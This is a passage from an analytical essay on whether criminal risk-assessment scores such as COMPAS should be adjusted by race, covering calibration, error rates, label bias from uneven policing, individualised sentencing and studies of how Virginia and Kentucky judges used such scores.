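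Validity in this sense mainly means that people with higher scores reoffend more often. A tool can pass that test and still be miscalibrated, as COMPAS is for women in Broward County.

A 2018 study by Mark Olver and colleagues suggests that some tools may understate the risk of Indigenous men. It examined the Static-99R and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender among men who had received treatment. Indigenous men had significantly higher rates of general violent reoffending than other men, even after the study accounted for their risk scores and how much they had changed in treatment. Lowering Indigenous men's scores would therefore seem to make the scores worse predictors of recorded violence. However, this may not be a wholly fair test of the tools, which are designed mainly for sexual offending.

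This is hard to reconcile with the Alberta court's finding that the tools overestimate risk. Label bias could explain both, because a tool could understate Indigenous men's recorded reoffending while overstating their actual reoffending. But the court said nobody had measured the effect. As the American figures on robbery and assault show, arrest records can also be biased in the opposite direction for violent crime. For now, Canadian judges have a legal duty to minimise an error of unknown size, whose direction may differ between tools and types of offence.

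### When an accurate score measures oppression

Nussbaum's main argument applies even to a tool that predicts equally well for everyone, because such a tool may still be measuring what the state has done to Indigenous people. Most current tools count problems with family, school, work and drugs or alcohol, all of which the Supreme Court of Canada has linked to colonialism. A man may score high on these tools partly because the state put his parents in a residential school and left his community poor.

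One common risk factor is having friends or relatives with criminal records. The scholar Patricia Monture-Angus, whom Nussbaum cites, wrote that Indigenous people are bound to score higher on it because more people in their communities have records. The usual remedy is for the offender to stop associating with these people, which may mean giving up his family. The assessment does not cover why police arrest so many people around him, or whether the state should change its conduct.

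This supports reducing an offender's blame more than it supports lowering the estimate of his risk, which may be real whoever caused it. Nussbaum largely accepts this, and finds a shorter sentence alone unsatisfying because it would leave communities no safer. Indigenous women and girls already suffer high rates of violence, and the state has often failed to protect them.

Nussbaum would instead let sentencing judges rule on the state's responsibility alongside the offender's. In one model, proposed by the law professor Marie Manikis, judges could identify how institutions contributed to a crime, recommend programmes and reduce the sentence where appropriate. Present law does not go that far. In *R v Morris* (2021), a case about anti-Black racism, the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to make dividing responsibility between the offender and society an aim of sentencing, though it said judges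 must acknowledge society's part in systemic racism. Nussbaum concedes that governments might ignore judges' recommendations. Still, the proposal addresses the problem in *Natomagan* more directly than a discount does, because a fixed sentence might have been possible if the necessary treatment programme had existed.

### England's dispute over pre-sentence reports

England and Wales had a related dispute in 2025 over who should get a pre-sentence report. The Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, planned to tell courts that they would normally need a report before sentencing someone from an ethnic, cultural or faith minority. The same guidance covered women, young adults and several other groups. The council argued that reports give judges better information and do not dictate a lighter sentence. Ministers and the Conservative opposition objected that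 access to a report should not depend on race or religion, and some critics called the plan "two-tier" justice.

The council suspended the guideline shortly before it was due to take effect. Parliament then passed the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025, which bars guidelines on these reports from referring to offenders' personal characteristics, including race, religion and cultural background. Judges can still order a report on any defendant when they need one. Parliament thus rejected a group-based rule that concerned only the gathering of information and would not have changed anyone's risk score. Canada's Parliament, by contrast, requires judges to pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders.

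## Whether an adjustment is unfair to defendants of other groups

Whether a group-based adjustment is fair is a separate question from whether it is lawful. A white man with a score of eight could object on moral grounds if a judge treats a Black man's eight as a six. If the two men are equally likely to reoffend, race is the only reason the white man is labeled high-risk and the Black man is not.

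The complaint relies on the principle that similarly risky people should be treated similarly, which Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend for most decisions of this kind. But two men with the same score may not pose the same risk. If police arrest Black men for conduct they ignore in white men, a score of eight may reflect less offending when the defendant is Black, and the white man then has no complaint under this principle. Some defenders of adjustment make this argument. Others accept that the risks are equal and say that a court should still treat the two men differently.

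### Hellman's defence of separate tracks

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends separate tracks but not separate cut points. Her argument is about disparate treatment, a legal category, but it also matters morally because the legal right to equal treatment presumably protects a moral right.

Hellman starts with two uses of race that American courts have accepted without strict scrutiny. The US Census asks people their race, and in *Morales v. Daley* (2000) a federal court in Texas upheld the question because collecting information differs from using it. The answers affect electoral districts and public spending, but Hellman thinks these effects are too remote to count. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), a federal appeals court held that police may also look for a Black suspect when a victim has described the attacker as Black. The officers were relying on a generalisation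 about how reliable victims' descriptions are, whereas racial profiling relies on a generalisation about Black people.

Hellman concludes that a racial classification is disparate treatment only if it affects people directly and relies on a generalisation about a racial group. She thinks a tool with separate tracks does neither. Race determines only which other facts the tool considers, so race's effect is indirect. The tool generalises about what a fact such as unstable housing indicates, given a person's race. She adds that, in one sense, the tool treats both groups alike, because it judges each by the facts relevant to that group. She acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either of her two examples.

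The philosophers Duncan Purves and Jeremy Davis reject both parts of this argument in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* Their two burglars, described earlier, have identical files, but only the white man gets the high-risk label, because drug convictions add fewer points on the Black track. If the white man were Black, he would not get the label. Nobody could link a census answer to what happens to a particular person in this way.

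Hellman could reply that race enters the calculation early, with other facts coming between it and the score. Purves and Davis therefore imagine a tool that scores everyone with one formula and then, as a last step, adjusts each score by race to match the one the tracks would have given. It is hard to see how the order of the arithmetic could make one tool fair and the other unfair.

They also think that tracks rely on racial generalisations. Any conclusion the tool gives about a particular defendant depends on a premise such as "Black people with unstable housing reoffend at this rate". This is narrower than "Black people reoffend at this rate", but it is still a generalisation about members of a racial group. Police who follow a victim's description need no such premise. The reply seems right on both points. Tracks may still be fairer than cut points, but only for some other reason.

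### Whether every white defendant would prefer the other standard

Purves and Davis suggest another reason. If the cut point is six for white defendants and eight for Black defendants, every white defendant has reason to want the Black standard even before his score is known, because it can only help him.

Separate tracks don't necessarily have this effect. Suppose unstable housing adds points only on the white track and a poor education adds points only on the Black track. A white defendant with stable housing and little schooling gets a lower score on the white track, while a white graduate with nowhere to live would get a lower score on the Black track. If the tracks also predict more accurately than a single formula, the false positive rate can fall in both groups. When that happens, the average member of each group benefits, though some individuals in each do worse.

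However, the tracks in the burglary example fail this test. A drug conviction adds more points on the white track and everything else counts the same, so white defendants with a drug conviction would do better on the Black track and no white defendant would do worse. The important difference is therefore between adjustments that can only favour one group and adjustments that can favour either. Tracks designed to correct for biased drug policing will usually be of the first kind.

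Purves and Davis argue that the white defendant's complaint deserves some weight, citing a principle that Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil proposed for criminal trials. Under this principle, lawmakers should not expose innocent members of one group to a higher chance of wrongful conviction before a court has heard any evidence. By analogy, lawmakers should not give white defendants who will not reoffend a higher chance of being labeled wrongly.

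But Black defendants can appeal to the same principle. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to get a medium or high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. For the principle to still support his objection, the white defendant has to add that his disadvantage comes from a rule that explicitly uses race, while theirs comes from the information in their files.

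Purves and Davis leave open whether separate cut points are permissible. Raising the cut point for Black defendants does not change white defendants' labels, because courts do not have a fixed number of low-risk labels to give. Separate cut points may also help to repair past injustice. Still, Purves and Davis suggest that a court able to choose should perhaps prefer tracks.

This concession covers only the defendants. In the two-group example used earlier, 130 of the 250 people who lost the high-risk label went on to reoffend, and some of those offences would have had victims. The case for accepting that harm depends on unequal error rates being unfair, which Purves and Davis assume for the sake of argument.

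### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates between groups are not in themselves unfair, using the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B. The teacher makes mistakes, but in both sections 80% of the papers given a B deserve it.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
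|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that this happened to 40% of the students who deserved an A in his section and only 10% in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but cannot say that the teacher treated his section unfairly, because he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B was just as likely to be wrong.

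Suppose the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, three of them to papers that deserved an A. Then 15% of the A papers in section 1 would have got a B, still far below the 40% in section 2. Yet Filbert should be glad to be in section 2, where the grading was more lenient.

Filbert's paper would get the same grade in section 1, because the same teacher would grade it by the same standards. This responds to a possible objection that 20% is the wrong figure for Filbert, since he knows he deserved an A and 40% of the students in his section who deserved an A got a B.

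Race differs from a course section because it can affect how the police treat a defendant. If a Black defendant had been white, the police might have stopped him less often, and his file might look different. He may therefore have a good reason to wish he had been in the other group. But that reason is the biased arrests, and he would still have it if the false positive rates were equal. Long accepts this, and thinks courts should correct scores that overstate offending because of biased policing.

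Equalising false positive rates can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the rates would mean setting a higher qualifying score for Black people. Anyone who thinks unequal rates are unfair in themselves has to accept this result, or explain why the rates matter only when a high-risk label leads to punishment.

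Long thinks the idea is attractive because it resembles a fair lottery. If 150 people are known to qualify for a trip with 120 places, men and women should have the same chance of missing out. But a judge does not know which defendants will not reoffend, so no such lottery is possible at sentencing.

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a related argument with coins. Suppose people in two rooms each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A tool uses that chance as the coin's score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. In the first room, 12 coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In the second, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average, ten coins land heads in each room. Among the coins that land tails, the tool wrongly predicts heads for 30% in the first room and 40% in the second. The base rates are equal and every score is exactly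 right, so it is hard to say that the tool is unfair to anyone in the second room.

Critics of Hedden, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reply that this argument does not apply to most automated decisions, and that equal error rates may be necessary for fairness in some widely used systems. The number on the coin is a fact about that coin, while a risk score is an estimate based on what happened to other people with similar records. Nobody can check that estimate against the defendant's true risk. This is a good reason to be less confident that a score is right, but it doesn't show that equalising the error rates would make the score any better.

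Hellman gives the most careful defence of judging fairness by error rates. She compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In the Broward data, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. At first sight, the difference looks like applying different standards of proof. English law traditionally held it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, and it would be unacceptable to apply that ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants.

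But Hellman concedes that the appearance is misleading, because if one group's files contain more evidence of risk, the ratio will differ even when the court applies the same standard to everyone. She treats a difference in the ratio as a warning sign that gives officials a reason to spend money on checking whether the data are biased.

A risk tool may also compound an earlier injustice. Suppose people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board keeps them in prison longer for that reason. Even if the prediction is accurate, the board adds to the harm that their abusers did to them. Hellman thinks something similar may happen when a tool counts a poor education against Black defendants whom the state sent to inferior schools.

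This is a serious objection to some inputs, but it does not support a discount by race. A white man whose parents abused him has the same claim as a Black man with the same childhood. The parole board could meet both claims by ignoring childhood abuse in every case.

### Costs and benefits to the whole group

Even if unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, an error may do more harm in one group than in another. Long gives a formula for the probability of reoffending above which detention is the better choice:

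threshold = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

Each pair of letters stands for the value of an outcome: correctly releasing someone (TN), wrongly detaining someone (FP), correctly detaining someone (TP) and wrongly releasing someone (FN). If the two correct outcomes count as zero and each mistake counts as −1, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly detaining a Black defendant does 1.5 times as much harm, and so counts as −1.5, the threshold for Black defendants rises to 60%.

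Long thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining those defendants. Wrongful detentions may also do more damage when they are concentrated in one community. In either case the extra harm would justify the higher threshold, so someone would have to measure it. Counting harm to people other than the defendant also carries a risk. Long asks whether a court could be more willing to detain irritating people because fewer people would miss them.

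Aziz Huq would judge a tool by its effect on a minority group as a whole. As Hellman describes his test, he asks whether the tool harms the group more than it benefits it. The benefits include protection from crime. About half of violent crimes in the United States between 2012 and 2015 involved a victim and an offender of the same race or ethnicity. If imprisoning another 100 Black defendants would prevent 20 assaults, 15 of them on Black victims, Huq would weigh those 15 assaults against the harm to the defendants, their families and their neighbours.

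Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, takes a similar view. Kasy argues that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of whoever makes the decision, such as a company's profits, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. Differences within groups matter in sentencing because the total welfare of Black people could improve while the Black defendants who go to prison are much worse off.

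Hellman objects that a benefit to other members of a group cannot make up for unfairness to the people the tool scores. She imagines an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Unskilled men who never took the exam might benefit from less competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

Her objection is persuasive on the question of fairness between defendants. Huq's test is still useful for a county deciding whether to adopt a tool or where to put a cut point, since the county has to consider victims anyway. But it does little to resolve the complaint of the white man with a score of eight. The test does not compare him with the Black man, and he may say that prison would harm his own family just as badly.

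### Whether a high score is weaker evidence against a Black defendant

One 2024 argument for giving scores different weights without setting separate cut points is that a court should require equally strong evidence before it punishes anyone, whatever their race, and that a high COMPAS score is weaker evidence against a Black defendant.

The argument uses ProPublica's figures. Among white defendants, 39% reoffended overall, compared with 59% of those labelled high risk, so the label raises the estimated chance of reoffending by about 20 percentage points. For Black defendants, it raises the estimate from 51% to 63%, or about 11 points before rounding. A low score raises the estimated chance that a defendant will not reoffend by about 16 points for a Black defendant and 11 for a white one. A judge would therefore give less weight to a Black defendant's high score and to a white defendant's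 low score. Unlike a higher cut point for Black defendants, this could leave some white defendants worse off than before.

The main problem is that the argument is based on how much the score changes the estimate, while the sentence depends on the final estimate. Once both men are labeled high-risk, the Black man is slightly more likely to reoffend, at 63% compared with 59%. His score adds less because the calculation starts him at 51% based on his race alone. A judge who applied this method consistently would have to start by presuming that Black defendants are more dangerous.

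A judge could instead start both men at the overall rate of 45%, while still treating the label as weaker evidence for the Black man. There is some basis for treating it that way, since the high-risk label was 1.6 times as common among Black defendants who reoffended as among those who did not, compared with 2.2 times for white defendants. But combining these figures with a starting point of 45% gives a risk of about 57% for the Black man and 65% for the white man. This puts them in the wrong order, because the judge has used race where it lowers the Black man's estimate but ignored it where it would raise his estimate.

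A COMPAS score summarises facts that are often already in the file, such as earlier arrests. A judge who treats the score as separate evidence counts those facts twice. This is a good reason to give the score less weight, but it applies to defendants of every race.

### Which kinds of unevenness answer the complaint

Unequal false positive rates do not show that an adjustment is fair to a white defendant who poses the same risk as a Black defendant. The rates can differ even when both men's scores are exactly right, and lowering only the Black man's score would then give different labels to two people with the same risk. A court could still defend treating them differently by showing that imprisonment does more harm to Black defendants, but that is an argument about harm and would apply even if the error rates were equal.

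If the tool predicts poorly for Black defendants, the judge can partly answer a white defendant's objection to the adjustment. Hellman discusses an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, and argues that its fairness depends on whether it gives men better or worse grades than they deserve. A risk score that predicts poorly overstates some defendants' risk and understates others'. The judge can therefore say that the adjustment follows the evidence if it moves every Black defendant's score towards the group's average, but not if it only lowers the high scores.

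An adjustment that corrects miscalibrated scores is not unfair to defendants of other groups. In Long's example, a score of eight means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants. A court that detains everyone with an eight accepts a 40% chance of a mistake for Black defendants and a 20% chance for white ones. Lowering the Black defendants' scores would remove this unequal treatment. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes that calibration is necessary for fairness, arguing that nobody thinks a hiring process is unfairly biased merely because it is uncalibrated. Even if that is correct, a white defendant's complaint about the adjustment fails, because his risk really is higher than that of a Black defendant with the same original score.

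The same reasoning can require a judge to raise scores, as it would for Black defendants with low COMPAS scores in Broward County.

Label bias also justifies the discount if someone has measured the bias and the discount is no larger than the error. But some white defendants would still have a valid complaint. Suppose a white man lives on the same heavily policed street as the Black man and has the same kind of minor drug arrests on his record. His score overstates his offending for the same reason, but a discount based on race would not correct it.

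## The objection that each defendant must be judged as an individual

A white man from a heavily policed street gets no race-based discount, because the discount depends on his race and not on his arrests. A Black man who gets the discount may also object, because it reflects only how the score performs on people of his race, and he may want the judge to look at what he has done.

A risk score already treats a defendant as one of a type. If police rearrested 60 of 100 past offenders who shared his characteristics, the tool may put his risk at 60%, as Pruss (2021) explains in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*. His own history goes into the calculation, but other people's histories determine how much it counts, because every weight in a regression formula depends on the data for everyone in the sample (Lightbourne, *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools*).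 The discount adds a second generalisation, that police records exaggerate what Black people have done, and applies it to him because of his ancestry, again without anyone checking whether it is true of him.

American sentencing law has long favoured attention to the individual. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the Supreme Court approved of judges using information about every aspect of a defendant's life, so people who commit the same offence may receive different sentences. Eric Loomis raised this objection against COMPAS itself and lost, because the score was only one factor his judge considered.

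The demand to be treated as an individual is vague, and Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that no reading of it explains why stereotyping is wrong. A defendant who makes this demand might have any of three complaints, which need separate answers: that a group's rate proves too little about him, that he did not choose the traits the court is using, or that the court should punish what he did and not what he might do.

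### What a group's rate proves about one person

Starr calls risk tools' predictions about individuals "wildly imprecise". According to a summary of Starr's argument in mathbabe's *The Dangers of Evidence-Based Sentencing* (2014), a tool may estimate quite accurately that 60% of people with a certain profile reoffend, but still provide little information about whether a particular defendant will.

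Courts have sometimes refused to sentence people on this kind of evidence. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, but the sentencing court knew only how much he was carrying when caught, so it multiplied that amount by eight. As Jorgensen recounts in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, a federal appeals court sent the case back for lack of specific evidence, and prosecutors returned with statistics on other smugglers who had used the same method and airport. The appeals court rejected those too, because they concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi.

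The usual reply is that all evidence about future conduct depends on generalisation. A judge who expects a man with a steady job and a new baby to stay out of trouble is relying on how such men have behaved before, even though the judge has no statistics on them. *Differences That Make a Difference* calls profiling, whether intuitive or computed, "a universal feature of human cognition and practice". *Shonubi* does not defeat this reply, because it concerned past conduct, and someone could in principle have weighed the heroin on each earlier trip. Nobody can witness a crime that has not happened yet, so a court that insisted on specific evidence of future conduct would have to stop predicting altogether.

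Adding more facts about the defendant does not resolve the objection. A formula with 200 inputs fits him more closely than one with five, but it still predicts what he will do from what others did. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) asks whether even a rule that used every relevant fact would respect a person's claim to be an exception to it.

So anyone who accepts the score cannot reject the discount merely because it is statistical, though they can still object that it is a poor statistic to rely on. Jorgensen suggests that before a court harms someone, its confidence should be resilient, meaning that further information would be unlikely to change it much. Evidence from group rates alone usually fails this test, and a discount by race fails it badly. Suppose the judge learns that all of a Black defendant's arrests came from a rural county with few police officers,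 where people of every race were equally likely to be caught. That information removes the reason for lowering his score, even though he is still Black.

### Traits the defendant did not choose

In a 2014 speech to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), Attorney General Eric Holder said that sentences should not rest on "unchangeable factors that a person cannot control", as NACDL reports. His examples were education, socioeconomic background and neighbourhood.

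Jorgensen turns this idea into a test for any fact that a court uses to predict crime. People must be able to control the fact deliberately and find out that the court uses it. If using it imposes burdens that people cannot avoid, it must also bring larger benefits to those same people. The test rules out age, sex and race. It also rules out neighbourhood, income, education and earlier contact with the police, because using them would further burden people for injustices they have already suffered. Dancy (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* that punishment should respond to choices people make when they have the knowledge and resources to choose otherwise. Some tools raise a person's score for parental neglect or for having experienced domestic violence.

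The objection is about which generalisations a court may use, so pointing out that all evidence relies on generalisation does not answer it. It applies as much to a judge's hunch about a man based on his bad neighbourhood as to a formula.

A tool that passed Jorgensen's test might not predict much. Age and number of earlier convictions together predict reoffending at least as well as COMPAS does, but the test excludes age. Jorgensen concedes that the remaining facts may predict too weakly to justify using a tool at all. It is also hard to say which facts people control. Sabera notes in *Beyond "Fairness"* that someone who went to a poorly funded school in a high-crime area is more likely to have friends with arrest records, so even a person's choice of friends partly reflects circumstances outside their control.

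Both defendants can use this argument, because each is scored on something he did not choose. The white man gets a higher score than the Black man because of his race, while the Black man's score has been higher because of how closely the police watched him. Jorgensen's approach would remove police contact from the formula, which would help anyone the police watched closely and require no judgement about race.

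Jorgensen doubts that using an unchosen trait is harmless just because it can only lower a score, since leniency for people with low scores goes mostly to those who were already better off. That worry applies less to a discount meant for a disadvantaged group, though such a discount would still exclude poor white defendants with the same kind of record.

### Punishing the offence or the forecast

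Holder also said that sentences should not rest on "the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place". The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that detaining someone because of a prediction, however accurate, denies him equal respect. Another philosopher, Antony Duff, argued that the state must presume people harmless until their own crimes show otherwise. Jorgensen, who discusses both, points out that a defendant awaiting sentence has already committed a crime, so Duff's presumption no longer applies to him.

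Sabera appeals to negative retributivism, the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. On this view, extra prison time for a high risk score punishes the defendant for something they have not done, and removing racial bias from the score would not make that punishment acceptable. Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, also warns that risk tools turn an autonomous person into "merely a predicted object".

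Someone who holds this view can accept that the forecast is perfect and still object, so defending statistical evidence does not answer them. Replying that courts forecast all the time does not help much either, because a common practice can still be wrong. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, describes criminal law as "oversaturated with prediction", from bail to parole.

Slobogin (2021) proposes a compromise that answers more of the complaint. Desert sets the range of possible sentences, and prediction matters only within that range. If an offence deserves between two and four years, a high score could lead to four years but never five. Sabera would still keep the score out of sentencing, but nobody would serve more than they deserve under this system.

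If Sabera is right, the judge should ignore the score for everyone. A judge who treated a Black man's score of eight as a six would still be sentencing him on a forecast, though a milder one. A discount could matter in Slobogin's system, but in this example it could change a sentence by at most two years.

### Two defendants with the same score

Even if courts may use forecasts and group data, a discount by race often goes to the wrong people. Suppose two men each have four drug arrests and a risk score of eight. Police make one arrest for every ten drug offences in the first man's district and one for every thirty in the second's. Four arrests then suggest about 40 offences by the first man and 120 by the second. If the first man is white and the second is Black, a discount for Black defendants lowers the second man's score, even though he has probably committed more offences.

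*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* uses the same reasoning. Among people with the same arrest record, those from heavily policed areas have probably offended less, if the area itself has little effect on crime.

The article cites two studies of uneven policing. One found that police in Seattle concentrated on certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. The other used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that some neighbourhoods got more tickets than their drivers' speed explained.

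The accuracy of a group discount depends on how many members of the group have inflated records. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants all have a score of eight. Sixty of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants come from a district where heavy policing has added two points to their scores. The other scores are correct.

| | Right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 120 | 80 | 0 |
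| Two points off for every Black defendant | 140 | 20 | 40 |
| Two points off for everyone from the district | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The discount by race improves the scores overall, but it leaves 60 of them wrong. It lowers 40 scores that were already right and does nothing for 20 white defendants whose scores are too high. If only 40 of the Black defendants came from the district, the discount would reduce the number of correct scores from 140 to 120, even though police would still have inflated Black defendants' records twice as often as white defendants'. A true statement about a group can therefore be a bad reason to change its members' scores.

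The last row looks perfect only because the example assumes that the district explains all of the error. A real district includes people the police have never bothered, and adjusting scores by district would be too generous to them.

For violent crime, the misfit can be worse. Fogliato and colleagues point out that uneven arrest rates distort people's criminal histories as well as the rearrests that tools try to predict. At the rates they found for simple assault, two arrests correspond to about eight recorded assaults in Memphis and about four in and around Nashville. These are averages and may not hold for people whom police arrest repeatedly. But if they are roughly right, the record of a Black man from Memphis with two such arrests understates his violence relative to that of a Nashville man with the same number, and a discount on his risk score would add to the error.

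The type of offence matters too. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools may underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose, because arrests for rape are rare. A judge who lowered a sex offender's score because of biased drug policing would be correcting an error that the offender's record may not contain.

### Looking behind the score

The alternative is to examine the defendant's own record. The law professor Benjamin Eidelson's account of individuality helps explain why this might be better. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, he argues that treating people as individuals means respecting them as autonomous, which requires taking seriously the evidence of how they have shaped their own lives. He does not think this requires ignoring statistics or even race. If racial bias has distorted some of the measures a university uses to assess applicants, he thinks respect for individuals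 favours taking race into account to cancel the bias.

A defender of the discount could say the same about arrest records. But Eidelson also says that an inference from race is disrespectful when it takes the place of better information about a person's choices. College admissions officers may be unable to find out how bias affected one applicant's marks, but a sentencing judge can often find out how a defendant came to be arrested. A flat discount gives the judge a reason not to look into the arrest.

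Suppose a Black man has a score of eight and five earlier arrests. Two were for theft and led to convictions. Three were for possessing marijuana, all after street stops in the same district, and prosecutors dropped the charges each time. To decide whether those three arrests deserve any weight, the judge needs the facts that went into the score, the police reports, the outcome of each case and, if possible, evidence of why the officers stopped him. A dropped charge does not prove he was innocent, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons. An arrest is weak evidence if the police report shows only that he was standing near a known drug market, and better evidence if he had drugs in his pocket, even though the officer may have had a bad reason for searching him.

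The judge then has to work out how much the doubtful arrests added to the score. The judge may be able to do this with the LSI-R by looking at the points for each answer. This is harder with COMPAS because the weights are secret, but a probation officer could run the assessment again without the three arrests. If the score fell from eight to six, the judge would know how much the arrests mattered, and if it stayed at eight, the dispute about them would not affect the score.

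Rerunning the tool without one man's doubtful arrests can also lower his score too far. The developer set the weights using other people's full records, which included doubtful arrests, so his cleaned record is being compared with their uncleaned ones. The second score is therefore better as a rough guide to how much the arrests matter than as a new estimate of his risk.

This method does not classify anyone by race, because a white man with the same three arrests would get the same reduction. That remains true when a defendant proves that an officer stopped him because he was Black. But a judge who examined only Black defendants' records this way would again be giving a benefit by race. A rule that applied whenever a score included drug arrests without convictions would avoid that. In *Natomagan*, the Alberta court instructed judges to look at the evidence of how discrimination affects a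 score. That instruction could lead to this kind of inquiry if judges applied it to particular entries in the record.

### Distortion that no single file shows

Some bias cannot be seen in any single record. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white drivers, and one in ten of each race carries illegal drugs. Police stop drivers for real traffic offences, and search 300 Black drivers and 100 white ones. They find drugs on 30 Black drivers and 10 white drivers. All 40 arrests are sound, because each driver broke a traffic rule and had drugs in the car. A judge would find nothing wrong with any one of these files. The bias lies in the searches that police did not make, and the white drivers who carried drugs but were not searched have no arrest file to examine.

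Looking behind the score also corrects only scores that are too high. Defence lawyers will point out arrests that should not count, but nobody is likely to mention the offences that a lightly policed man committed without being caught, so his score will stay too low.

A judge can partly address the problem by applying the aggregate evidence to a kind of arrest instead of a kind of person. If research showed that police in this city searched Black drivers three times as often as white drivers, without finding drugs more often, the judge could give little weight to any possession arrest that followed a traffic stop. This would help both the 30 Black drivers and the 10 white ones. The judge would still be generalising, but about something in the defendant's file, and a Black defendant with no such arrest would get no benefit.

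It would also discard some real information, because all 40 drivers did have drugs. A court might accept that loss for a minor drug offence, but it would be harder to accept for robbery, where the evidence that arrests exaggerate Black people's offending is also much weaker.

Few courts have such research about their own police. A judge also cannot use this method to correct the weights in the formula, because errors in the weights come from thousands of other people's records and do not appear in the defendant's file.

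## How judges use scores in practice, and who should correct them

A judge trying to correct errors in a tool's weights has only a general warning, such as the Wisconsin caution, and their own sense of how much the warning should matter. Most studies of how judges use risk scores examine bail hearings. The main exception is research on Virginia's felony courts.

### Felony sentencing in Virginia

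In July 2002, Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies if they had no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The legislature wanted to keep about a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of custody, so the state's sentencing commission set the cutoff to include the lowest-risk 25%. If a defendant scores below the cutoff, the judge sees a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment. The score appears further back in the worksheets.

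Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut point with defendants just above it. The two groups posed nearly the same risk, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

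The tool did not reduce imprisonment overall, because judges became harsher towards defendants without the recommendation by about as much as they became more lenient towards those with it. Reoffending did not clearly fall either. In the 2024 version of their article, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Black defendants had substantially higher scores, but the statewide gap between Black and white defendants' sentences did not detectably change. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a relative increase of about 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut point, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants', and their chance of incarceration rose by about four percentage points, though the second result is less certain. Stevenson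 and Doleac call the wider gap among these judges a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it because these judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

They also looked at who benefited when judges departed from the tool. Among people who scored too high for the tool to recommend diversion, judges diverted Black defendants about three percentage points less often than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. That is a fairly large difference, since judges diverted only 16% of high scorers. It is the opposite of what we would expect if judges thought the scores were biased against Black defendants and compensated with leniency. Among low scorers, the difference was not statistically significant.

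Judges did adjust for age, and were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score. After courts began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants', but a simulation suggests it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges can evidently offset scores in a consistent direction when they share a reason to, such as the long tradition of leniency towards the young. They have no comparable shared practice of lowering Black defendants' scores.

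Prosecutors share responsibility for the pattern with judges, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and many plea agreements specify the sentence.

The tool's influence also faded. The difference in sentences at the cut point was largest in the first two years and was often indistinguishable from zero after that. In a survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered the results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge compared using the tool to going to a psychic. According to the Prison Policy Initiative, 29% were very familiar with the tool.

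Scores can also affect how judges treat poor defendants. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave practising judges a written description of a case. According to Stevenson and Doleac's summary, risk assessment widened the gap between the sentences of poorer and better-off defendants, possibly by triggering negative stereotypes about the poor. If a similar effect occurs in court, a defendant's poverty could count against him both in the score and in how the judge reads it.

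### Bail judges and recommendations

In June 2011, a Kentucky law added a recommendation that bail judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges already knew whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, and the scoring method did not change. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. The study covers more than 130,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 and uses high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group.

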